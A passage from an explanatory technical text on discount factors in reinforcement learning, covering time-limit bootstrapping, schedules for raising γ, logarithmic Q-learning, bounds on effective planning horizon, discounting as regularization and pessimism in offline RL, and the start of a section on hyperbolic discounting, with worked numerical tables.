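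| Steps from the larger goal | Value if the time limit counts as an ending | Value without a time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

In a cell four steps from the larger goal and one step from the smaller one, moving to the smaller goal is worth 20 − 1 = 19. Moving toward the larger goal is worth 12.0 if the time limit is treated as an ending, so the agent takes the smaller goal. Otherwise it is worth 44.6, and the agent heads for the larger one. The first case matches Pardo and colleagues' observation that the standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

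The right correction depends on whether the time limit belongs to the task. If only the first three steps count, nothing after them has any value, and the agent needs the remaining time as part of its input. If the limit is just a convenience for training, the target should include the discounted estimate at the next state even when the episode stops there. With this change, the agent in the grid learned to head for the larger goal from everywhere. Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot, using a method that trains a policy directly. Its training episodes lasted only 200 steps, but it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

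*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports similar gains, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the correction as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience.

Atari agents seldom reach their five-minute limit, so the error matters less for them. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 459 steps away carry so little weight that the limit could noticeably affect only about the last tenth of a full five-minute game. A higher γ would extend the effect to earlier parts of the game. The original network's training also treated the loss of a life as the end of the game, which happens far more often. The network's outputs therefore leave out everything the agent could score with its remaining lives.

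### Raising the discount during training

Since errors compound faster at high discounts, one might train with a low γ first and raise it once the estimates have improved. François-Lavet and colleagues tried this in 2015. After every 250,000 steps, they replaced γ with

1 − 0.98(1 − γ)

which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. Their discount reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, or 80 increases, so it must have started at about 0.95. The horizon therefore grew from about 20 steps to 100.

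Five networks trained this way on each of five games, and another five trained with γ fixed at 0.99. Each run's score is its best evaluation over 20 million steps.

| Game | Average, fixed γ | Average, rising γ | Change | Median, fixed γ | Median, rising γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | +64% | 7,930 | 13,063 |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | +50% | 4,280 | 2,583 |
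| Enduro | 846 | 996 | +18% | 821 | 978 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | +12% | 8,496 | 9,880 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | −2% | 365 | 354 |

The Q-bert result is convincing, since all five runs with a rising γ beat all five with a fixed one. The Seaquest average is misleading because two runs with a rising γ scored 11,717 and 11,030, while the other three scored between 2,570 and 2,583, below every run with a fixed γ. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low γ reduces exploration and can leave the agent stuck in a local optimum. In one such Seaquest run, they got the agent out of the optimum by making it play more random moves.

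Raising the discount during training mostly made learning faster. By 50 million steps, the network with a fixed discount had reached 12,958 on Q-bert, compared with 13,997 for the rising discount, and it was slightly ahead on Seaquest and Breakout. Scores improved more when the learning rate also started at twice its usual value and shrank as γ rose, reaching 16,124 on Seaquest and 14,996 on Q-bert.

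On Q-bert and Seaquest, they also let γ keep rising past 0.99, and the scores fell sharply. They attribute the drop to severe overestimation, based on the network's average value estimate. Correct values also grow with γ, so a higher average alone doesn't prove overestimation. But the agent was collecting fewer points while its estimates were high, which is consistent with overestimation.

### Why low discounts fail on a simple chain

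Low discount factors keep the bias small but cause a separate problem, which van Seijen and colleagues isolated in 2019 with a chain of 50 states. The agent can move left or right, and with some probability it moves the opposite way. Reaching the left end gives a positive reward, reaching the right end gives a negative one, and there are no other rewards. Moving left is best in every state at every discount factor, so any failure must come from the learning process.

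They also removed exploration by updating every state and action in turn. They replaced the neural network with a simpler approximation in which groups of 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states share adjustable weights. The groups overlap so that the weights can represent any set of values exactly. A group size of 1 amounts to an ordinary table.

A policy scored 1 if it moved left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise. The table worked at every discount factor. With shared weights, performance collapsed when γ fell below a threshold, which was higher for larger groups. This was still true after 100,000 rounds of updates.

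The usual explanation for poor performance at low discount factors was that they make the action gaps too small. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this by making all the rewards 100 times larger, which makes every gap 100 times larger too. If small gaps were the cause, lower discount factors should then have worked, but the results hardly changed.

Perhaps the gaps were too small compared with the values themselves. To test this, they raised every value by 100 without changing the gaps, by adding 100(1 − γ) to the reward for each ordinary step and 100 to the reward for the last one. (If the next state is worth an extra 100, the current one gains 100(1 − γ) + γ × 100 = 100.) This made the gaps smaller relative to the values, so performance should have got worse if this were the problem, but again it hardly changed.

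They concluded that the problem is how much the gaps between action values differ from state to state. In the simplest version of the chain, the agent never slips, and the reward is 1 at the left end and 0 at the right. In a state n moves from the left end, moving left is worth γⁿ⁻¹. Moving right first adds two steps, so it is worth γⁿ⁺¹. The gap is therefore γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ²), which shrinks as n grows.

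| γ | Gap one move from the reward | Gap 41 moves from the reward | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | about a trillion |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0028 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.5 |

Close to the reward, the gap is largest at the lowest discount. An error of one in a million makes no difference there, but it is far larger than the gap at the other end of the chain. Training minimises squared error, which van Seijen and colleagues suggest pushes towards errors of similar size in all states. When neighbouring states share weights, the approximation then can't be precise enough where the gaps are tiny. They present this as a possible explanation that needs more experiments.

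They measure the unevenness with the *action-gap deviation*, κ, which is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the action gap over all states where the gap isn't zero. If all the gaps are equal, κ is 0. A κ of 1 means that the gaps typically differ from their geometric average by a factor of ten. Multiplying every reward by 100 adds 2 to all the logarithms, which leaves κ unchanged, and adding 100 to every value doesn't affect the gaps at all. Both failed tests are therefore consistent with the new explanation.

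### Learning values on a logarithmic scale

If uneven gaps are the problem, evening them out should make low discounts usable. Van Seijen and colleagues' method, logarithmic Q-learning, stores a transformed value instead of the Q-value x:

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

Here c sets the scale and d the starting values. On the simplest chain, the gap between the logarithms of γⁿ⁻¹ and γⁿ⁺¹ is 2 ln(1/γ) wherever the agent is. The small term γᵏ is needed because zero has no logarithm. It also sets the smallest value the method can represent well, roughly the value of a reward of 1 k steps away.

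To update an estimate, the method converts the stored value at the next state back to an ordinary Q-value, computes the usual target, and takes the target's logarithm.

When outcomes are random, averaging the logarithms of the targets underestimates the value, because the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. For example, if a target is 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half, its average is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The method therefore does part of the averaging on ordinary values, with a separate step size, before it takes the logarithm. If that step size shrinks to zero in the right way, the estimates converge to the ordinary Q∗ in the tabular case.

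Negative values have no logarithm either, so the method learns one function for the positive rewards and another for the sizes of the negative ones. It chooses an action by subtracting the second from the first.

Logarithmic Q-learning performed well on the full chain with slipping at all discount factors, including those at which ordinary Q-learning had failed. Both methods have the same fixed point, so the difference is entirely in how easily the approximation can reach it.

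The deep version, LogDQN, gives a less clear answer. On six Atari games, van Seijen and colleagues tried discounts from 0.84 to 0.99. The ordinary network did best at 0.99 and LogDQN at 0.96, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 25. LogDQN then performed strongly at 0.96 across 55 games. But discounts of 0.5 and 0.1 didn't help on the six test games, possibly because the other settings suited a network trained at 0.99. They also doubt that the lower discount explains all of LogDQN's success. The Atari results show that a logarithmic network can play well with a shorter horizon, but only the chain isolates the reason. (Van Seijen and colleagues wanted low discounts to work because they sometimes produce a better total score, which is a separate question.)

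### Discounts in recent agents

A more recent agent, described in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), also raises γ during training. It matches human scores on a set of 26 Atari games after 100,000 steps of play, or about two hours. The agent makes many updates from little data, and networks trained this way tend to overfit to their early experience, so it partly resets its weights every 40,000 updates. After each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over 10,000 updates, which lengthens the horizon from 33 steps to 333.

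Schwarzer and colleagues cite the 2015 experiments by François-Lavet and colleagues as the motivation for their discount schedule, and their agent did worse when they replaced the schedule with a fixed discount. The schedule ends at 0.997, above the point where scores fell in those experiments. So 0.99 was a limit for the network and training method of 2015, not for deep Q-learning in general. The schedule isn't essential either, since the agent that Chen and colleagues built in 2026 keeps γ at 0.99, controls instability by other means, and is competitive on the same 26 games.

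The best discount can also depend on how the designer writes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* trained a double DQN to tune an evolutionary search program and compared five discounts under three versions of the reward: the plain reward, the reward divided by the problem size, and the reward minus a constant at every step. The table covers a problem of size 100, with ten training runs per setting. It shows how much longer the program ran than with a rule derived from theory, averaged over training, so lower is better.

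| γ | Plain reward | Divided by problem size | Constant subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.32 | 3.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.995 | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.02 |
| 0.9998 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 4.22 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 4.26 |

With the plain reward, the two highest discounts are clearly best. A good run of the search program takes about 150 steps at this size, so the 100-step horizon of γ = 0.99 doesn't cover all of it. With the constant subtracted, γ = 0.99 is best by a wide margin, and 0.9998 and 1 are nearly as bad as 0.9.

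The constant encourages exploration by lowering the true values, so that actions the agent has not tried keep relatively high estimates. In a task without an end, subtracting 3 from every reward would lower all values by 300 at γ = 0.99 and by 15,000 at γ = 0.9998. The study proposes that such large shifts destabilise learning. This explanation seems incomplete, because these episodes do end, which limits the shift, and the size of the network's updates levelled off instead of exploding. The updates were also about as large at γ = 0.99, where learning went well. A penalty on every step also favours shorter runs directly, so the three rewards differ in more than how easy they are to learn from.

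One way to avoid tuning γ is to let the agent learn it. *AdaGamma* (2026) tests this with agents that learn both a policy and value estimates, and that can use a different discount in each state. When training adjusted γ to reduce the squared difference between output and target, the discount became nearly the same in all states and, without extra constraints, fell to the lowest value allowed. This makes sense because a lower γ gives less weight to the uncertain part of the target and leaves mostly the immediate reward, which is easier to predict. Prediction error can measure how well a network has learned the quantity that γ defines, but minimising it is a poor way to choose γ.

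## Why can a shorter horizon than the task's produce a better agent?

In the three-state game, training at γ = 0.5 lowers the agent's score by 4 points however well it learns. Planning with a lower discount than the one used for evaluation can still help an agent that learns from limited data, though it could never help one that knew everything about its task. The learning agent's estimates of distant rewards depend on many uncertain steps, and if it gives them full weight, it may choose actions because of chance patterns in the data. A lower discount then works as *regularization*, a restraint on learning that reduces overfitting.

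Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, answered this question for an agent that plans with a model. The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for that model at a training discount γ. It then follows the policy in the real task, where the evaluation discount γe applies. The *planning loss* is the difference in expected return between the best possible policy and the agent's policy, both discounted by γe, from the starting state where that difference is largest.

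### A bound with two terms

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, that the agent knows them, and that it has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ Rmax (γe − γ)/((1 − γe)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ.

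The *bias term*, on the left, equals Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γe) − 1/(1 − γ). This is the most return the agent could overlook because of the lower discount, and it is zero when γ = γe. The *estimation term*, on the right, shrinks with more data but grows with the square of the training horizon. One factor of the horizon comes from the size of the values, since a mistake about the next state can lose that much value, and the other comes from the agent's ability to repeat the mistake at every step.

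One example is a task with 10 states, 2 actions, Rmax = 1 and γe = 0.99, where δ = 0.05, n = 200,000 and all 1,024 policies are counted as possible.

| γ | Effective horizon | Bias term | Estimation term | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 1.2 | 91.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 4.7 | 84.7 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 29.2 | 79.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 116.7 | 116.7 |

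If H is the training horizon and c is the square root in the formula, the sum is 100 − H + 2cH². It is smallest at H = 1/(4c), or about 43 steps. Since c is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon, up to the task's own horizon.

The bound is very loose. No policy in this example can lose more than 100, so even the best row, which took 200,000 samples of every action, guarantees little. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) evaluated the bound for random tasks of this size and found the U shape only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples. When they measured the actual losses, the U was much more robust and appeared with a few dozen short runs of data. The bound gives a reason for using a shorter horizon, but it is too loose to use for choosing γ.

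### Why fewer policies can be optimal at a low discount

If an agent knows all the rewards but not where its actions lead, it can still find the best policy for γ = 0, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Barring ties, there is only one such policy, and errors about where actions lead can't affect it.

As γ rises, the best policy depends more on the transitions, so more policies are optimal in some possible world. Jiang and colleagues prove that any policy optimal in some world at one γ is also optimal in some world at every higher γ. For example, a policy that is optimal in one world at γ = 0.9 is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a slower version of that world, which on each step stays in the same state with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. Every policy is worth exactly ten times as much in the slower world at γ = 0.99 as in the original at γ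 = 0.9, so the best policy is the same in both.

For γ close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, provided that some states offer better rewards than others. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 policies. The proof uses two states that the agent can never leave, one with a high reward and one with a low reward. We can choose any policy for the other states and have its actions lead to the high-reward state and all other actions lead to the low-reward one. With a long enough horizon, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate reward, so the chosen policy is optimal.

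The more policies a planner can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them looks better in the model than it really is. Arumugam and colleagues call the result *planner overfitting*. Jiang and colleagues had left open whether the number of candidate policies grows gradually with γ or jumps. Arumugam and colleagues found that it grows gradually in random tasks, so γ can be used for fine adjustment.

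The counting argument applies only when the rewards are known, because if they could vary too, any policy could be optimal at any discount. For estimated rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They show by experiment, but do not prove, that this measure rises with γ.

Discounting is one way to restrain a planner. Arumugam and colleagues also tried keeping the discount at 0.99 and having the planner find the best policy among those that take a random action with probability ε. An intermediate ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the amount of data grew. The resulting curves look like a mirror image of those for the discount.

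### Random tasks and limited search

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to any of 5 states, with random probabilities, and mean rewards lay between 0 and 1. Each dataset contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random moves, and they generated 1,000 datasets of each size per task. They planned with discounts from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated every policy with a discount of 0.99.

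The loss was lowest at an intermediate discount. The best discount, averaged over all the tasks, rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, even though the evaluation discount was 0.99. It also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual task. This is also a reason to raise γ during training, as some of the Atari agents do.

In these tasks, though, a short horizon misses little. Each action moves the agent at random to any of half the states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps.

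A similar pattern appeared when the agent had a perfect simulator but not enough time to use it. In RockSample, a standard planning problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, Jiang and colleagues used a search method that simulates possible futures from the current state. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, an intermediate search depth gave the highest total reward, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations. Here, too little computation made the search's estimates of the future inaccurate in much the same way.

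To choose γ in practice, they used cross-validation. They split the recorded transitions into three parts, planned a policy for each candidate discount in a model built from two of them, and evaluated it at γe in a model built from the third, using each part once as the test data. Over 10,000 random tasks, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount for each data size, while no single discount did well at all of them. The method has a known bias. A model built from little test data makes the world look less random than it is, which can lead the method to overestimate how good a short-sighted policy is.

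The accuracy of the model limits the horizon, so anything that improves the model should lengthen the horizon. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) considered an agent that faces a series of related tasks and has only a few samples from each. Their method blends the transition frequencies in the current task with the average over earlier tasks. In a random ten-state task, as they gave more weight to an accurate prior estimate, the best discount rose and the loss fell, with no additional samples from the task.

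### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

A deep Q-network doesn't build a model, so the policy-counting argument doesn't apply to it directly. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more direct connection in temporal-difference learning, the family of bootstrapped updates to which Q-learning belongs. They start with V(s), the estimated value of state s under a fixed policy. With weights θ and step size α, one update at discount γ is

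θ + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ] ∇V(s)

= θ + α(γ/γe) [ (γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − (γe/γ)V(s) ] ∇V(s)

= θ + α′ [ ξr + γeV(s′) − V(s) ] ∇V(s) − α′ ∇( λV(s)² )

where α′ = αγ/γe, ξ = γe/γ and λ = (γe − γ)/(2γ).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the quantity fastest. The second line factors out γ/γe, which leaves the next state's value multiplied by γe. The third splits (γe/γ)V(s) into V(s) and ((γe − γ)/γ)V(s), and the second part is the gradient of a penalty on the squared value.

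Learning with γ is therefore the same, update for update, as learning with γe while penalising large values, provided that the rewards are slightly larger and the steps slightly smaller. For γe = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, λ is 0.04/1.9, or about 0.021. The rewards grow by 4.2% and the steps shrink by 4.0%. (This λ goes with a loss of half the squared error. If the loss is the whole squared error, the coefficient doubles.)

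Amit and colleagues prove the same identity for learning Q-values under a fixed policy and for targets that include several real rewards. The algebra doesn't depend on how the learner computes the next state's value, so the identity also holds for plain gradient steps towards a deep Q-network's target, which uses the maximum over actions.

A penalty of 0.021 sounds mild, but its effect on the values can be huge. Take a single state that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. Its value is 100 at γe = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.95. In the penalised version, learning stops when

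1.0421 + 0.99V − V − 0.0421V = 0

which also gives V = 20. More data won't move the estimate towards 100, because 20 is where the learning rule comes to rest. A "regularized estimate of the 0.99 value" and an "estimate of the 0.95 value" are two descriptions of the same number. The word "regularized" is apt when the designer cares about the return at 0.99 and uses 0.95 to get there.

The penalty also depends on the data, because it averages V² over the recorded states. The more often a state appears, the more strongly its value is pulled towards zero, and a state that never appears gets no pull. When the values are stored in a table and the data cover the states evenly, the penalty is the same as an ordinary L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights to the loss. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower discount to help most when the data cover the states evenly.

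### Tests on small grids and simulated robots

They tested this on 1,000 random tasks, each a 4×4 grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. One random cell had a mean reward of 1, and the others had means between −0.5 and 0.5. Each cell also had its own random probability that a move out of it would succeed. The learner estimated the values of a policy that moves at random, and its error was the distance between its estimates and the true values at γe = 0.99.

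When the data consisted of only a few 50-step runs, training with a lower discount factor reduced the error considerably, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. An L2 penalty with γ kept at 0.99 gave about the same improvement. The results were similar when the error measured only whether the values ranked the states correctly. Least-squares temporal-difference learning, which solves for the fixed point directly instead of approaching it in small steps, benefited from regularization at every data size tested.

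Two more tests with the least-squares method varied the kind of data:

- With 400 separately sampled transitions, a lower discount helped more when the samples covered the states evenly, as expected. The L2 penalty followed the same pattern, although its strength doesn't depend on how often a state appears, so the identity can't be the whole explanation.
- With two runs of 50 steps, a lower discount helped more when the *mixing time* was long, meaning that the agent's position depended on its starting point for many steps. Short runs then give a poor picture of the whole grid.

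Slow mixing also makes distant consequences matter more, which should make a short horizon more harmful, but in these tests the shortage of representative data evidently mattered more. Both tests measure only how accurately the learner evaluates a fixed policy, and more accurate values don't always lead to better actions.

Amit and colleagues tested the choice of actions in a separate experiment. In each of five rounds, their agent collected short runs, estimated Q-values and switched to the greedy policy, except that it made one move in ten at random. A lower discount factor and an L2 penalty again gave similar improvements, and the two together did considerably better than either alone.

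They then moved to MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control jointed robots, and limited the agent to 200,000 steps or fewer. They trained the agents with TD3, which learns Q-values together with a separate policy network. They judged each agent by its total undiscounted reward, averaged over at least 20 training runs per setting. Discounts around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower discounts were generally better with fewer steps.

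The best settings varied widely between robots, and the L2 penalty no longer matched the lower discount, improving results less on some robots and more on others, especially with very little data. Shrinking a neural network's weights is a different restraint from shrinking its outputs, so there is no reason to expect the same results. Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best discount separately for each task and amount of data.

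### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. If it overrates an action that the recordings barely cover, it can't correct the estimate by trying the action. Most offline methods are therefore deliberately pessimistic. For example, they may keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated value of uncertain ones.

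Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a lower discount is itself a form of pessimism. Suppose the agent trusts its model only up to a point. With probability 1 − ε the next state follows the model, and with probability ε it could be anything. An agent that prepares for the worst assumes that in the second case it lands in the state with the lowest value, V_min. Its value equation is then

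V(s) = max [ r + γe(1 − ε) E[V(s′)] + γeε V_min ]

The last part is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The rest is ordinary planning with a discount of (1 − ε)γe. An agent that plans at 0.95 in a task with γe = 0.99 therefore makes the same choices as one that plans at 0.99 and assumes a 4% risk on every step of landing in the worst possible state.

This pessimism is crude because the 4% applies equally to an action that the dataset contains a thousand times and to one that it doesn't contain at all, whereas a careful agent would be much more pessimistic about the second. Hu and colleagues say this is why a lower discount alone falls short of the best offline methods. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a finer adjustment, in which the agent learns how much its model's errors accumulate around each state and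 plans less far ahead where they are large.

Hu and colleagues first tested a tabular learner on random tasks with 900 states and 10 actions, using data that left out half of all state-action pairs. The learner identified which actions were in the data imperfectly, so it sometimes relied on values that no data supported. As these mistakes became more common, the discount factor that gave the smallest error fell.

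They then used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. For three simulated robots, they combined 50 runs by a moderately good policy with up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table shows the scores of TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the recorded actions. A score of 0 is roughly random play and 100 is roughly expert play.

| Random fragments added | Walker, γ = 0.99 | Walker, γ = 0.95 | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Hopper, γ = 0.95 | Half-cheetah, γ = 0.99 | Half-cheetah, γ = 0.95 |
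| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 15.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The data in the last row still contain the good runs, yet with a discount of 0.99 the walker and the hopper lose nearly all of their score. At 0.95 the random fragments barely affect their scores. But the lower discount lowers the walker's score by about 10 points when the data are clean, and it makes almost no difference to the half-cheetah. BCQ, another method that stays close to the recorded actions, shows the same reversal on the walker. On clean data it scores 59.6 at 0.99 and 51.5 at 0.95, but with 100 fragments it scores 18.6 at 0.99 and 52.1 at 0.95. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, but the collapses are too large to be chance.

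Hu and colleagues also tested SAC-N, which combines SAC, a method designed for agents that can keep exploring, with an ensemble of N Q-networks. On a half-cheetah dataset of mixed early experience, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 0.6 to 28.1. With a simulated hand, the score for twirling a pen rose from 3.6 to 97.1, and at γ = 0.9 the score for opening a door rose from 2.2 to 106.4. The agent failed to move a ball to a target at either discount. They present these results as the effect of discounting without other pessimism. This is doubtful for the hand, because the agent used 50 Q-networks, and Hu and colleagues themselves list such ensembles among the pessimistic methods.

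Scarce demonstrations have a similar effect when the reward is unknown. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and then plans with it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound with the same bias term as Jiang and colleagues' result and an estimation term that shrinks as the number of expert decisions grows. They recommend learning the discount together with the reward, even if the expert's true discount is available. Doing this with cross-validation worked in all four of their test tasks.

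### When a shorter horizon stops helping

With enough data, only the bias term remains, so the best discount should rise back towards γe. Hu and colleagues observed this as they increased the number of good runs for TD3+BC from 0 to 1,000. The best discount also rose when they restrained the agent more in another way, such as by making it imitate the recorded actions more closely.

The loss from using a short horizon depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, studies planning with an accurate model, where a shorter horizon's only benefit is saving computation because there is no overfitting to prevent. One property it identifies is the *action variation*, the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0 to 2. If it is 0, as when a system recommends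 products to a stream of unrelated customers, the agent's actions don't affect its future situation, and a myopic agent loses nothing. The other main quantity is the largest difference in value between any two states. When both quantities are at their maximum, the paper's bound on the loss reduces to the bias term in the 2015 formula, so that term describes the worst case.

In offline learning, a shorter horizon sometimes works better even when the reward arrives late. Hu and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the end of a maze. In the small maze, γ = 0.99 scored 87.4 and γ = 0.98 scored 86.7. In the largest maze, γ = 0.99 scored 37.8 and γ = 0.98 scored 45.7. Presumably, errors built up over the longer route, and reducing them helped more than shortening the horizon hurt. The experiment compared only these two discounts, whose horizons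 are 100 and 50 steps, so it doesn't show how a much shorter horizon would do.

A lower discount factor can also do harm because of how an algorithm uses it. Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, expected a lower γ to help when the agent has very few expert runs and a larger set of mixed recordings. They tried two existing methods on the hopper with one expert run, and performance only fell as they lowered γ from 0.99. Both methods train the agent to visit the same states as the expert and discount the agent's later visits, but they don't discount the expert's. This mismatch hardly matters at 0.99 but grows as γ falls. After Ahn and colleagues corrected it, tuning γ gave better results than earlier methods with explicit regularization.

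### When the agent can't see the whole state

Most practical agents get only partial information about their situation. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) argue that this favours shorter horizons, because an agent that can't tell states apart has less control over where it ends up.

They generated 10,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. For each version they lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the best policy changed. Above that point, lowering γ doesn't make the policy any worse. The point tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. With a single observation, the agent has to take the same action everywhere, and γ = 0 was enough to find the best one.

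Their agents had no memory and chose actions from the current observation alone. An agent that remembers past observations can recover some of the hidden information, so it may benefit more from a long horizon.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with discounts between 0 and 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. They trained ten agents for each combination, using a method that learns a policy directly. Without noise, the highest discount worked best. With moderate noise, a lower discount could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The moderate-noise result fits their argument, but noise also makes learning harder, so overfitting could produce the same pattern.

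### Supplying the missing long-term information

A lower discount suppresses good and bad information about the distant future alike. If the designer already has a rough idea of how valuable each state is, the agent can use it to fill the gap. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call such a guess a *heuristic*, h(s), and add it to the reward. For Q-learning, the training target becomes

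y = r + (γe − γ)h(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The next state still has a total weight of γe, but that weight is now split between the guess h and the agent's own estimate. If h is exactly right, the fixed point is the Q∗ for γe, whatever γ is. If h is 0 everywhere, this is ordinary training with a lower discount factor.

The three-state game shows how good the guess has to be. Let γe = 0.9, so the true values of B and C are 9 and 10, and suppose the agent trains with γ = 0.5.

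| Heuristic for B and C | Dig in B | Dig in A | Collect in A | Greedy choice in A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | collect |
| 4.5 and 5 (half the true values) | 7 | 5.3 | 6 | collect |
| 7.2 and 8 (80%) | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6 | dig |
| 9 and 10 (true values) | 9 | 8.1 | 6 | dig |

A guess 20% too low is good enough here, but one 50% too low isn't. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall into a part due to imperfect learning of the shorter problem and a bias due to errors in the heuristic. They show that heuristics that don't overestimate what the agent can achieve keep the bias small. Because any heuristic may be wrong, their method gradually phases it out by raising γ towards γe during training.

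They tested this on simulated robots with SAC, which learns a policy and Q-values together, and made 30 training runs per setting. For four robots, they learned the heuristic from recordings of earlier agents. They wrote one by hand for a robot arm that got no positive feedback until it reached its target, basing it mainly on the arm's distance from the target. The arm learned much faster with the heuristic than with standard SAC, which struggled to learn at all. The other robots also learned faster, but the half-cheetah gained only a little, and the swimmer may have settled on a worse final policy.

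For the four robots with learned heuristics, Cheng and colleagues also ran the method with h = 0, which lowers the discount without replacing the missing information. This gave no improvement over SAC with the same starting policy. They had already tuned SAC's discount for each robot, so SAC probably already had any benefit that a shorter horizon alone could give. A shorter horizon helped when combined with the learned heuristic. The hopper did best when the training discount was about 0.95 times the tuned one, and its performance dropped when they raised that factor above 0.98.

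## Can a Q-network estimate hyperbolically discounted value?

When a game has a constant but unknown chance of ending on each step, the right weights fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. *Hyperbolic discounting* has this pattern. It gives a reward t steps away the weight

1/(1 + kt)

where k, a positive number, sets how steeply the weights fall. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

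### A million today or 1.1 million tomorrow

Fedus and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stranger who offers you $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today. But if the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day gives both answers:

| Days until the smaller sum | Value of $1 million | Value of $1.1 million a day later | Choice |
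| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.550 | $1 million |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | tie |
| 365 | 0.00273 | 0.00300 | $1.1 million |

The extra day halves the reward's weight at the start, but after a nine-day delay it multiplies the weight by 10/11, which exactly cancels the 10% premium. With a fixed γ, you would always wait if γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and never wait if it is below, however far away the rewards are.

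### Why the Bellman equation fails

Q-learning uses only one number about the future, the value of the next state. With hyperbolic weights this isn't enough. Let k = 1 and compare two possible next states, one that gives 1 point at once and one that gives 2 points a step later. Measured from the next state, both rewards are worth 1. Measured from the current state, they are one and two steps away, so they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. A target of the form "reward plus some constant times the next value" would be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

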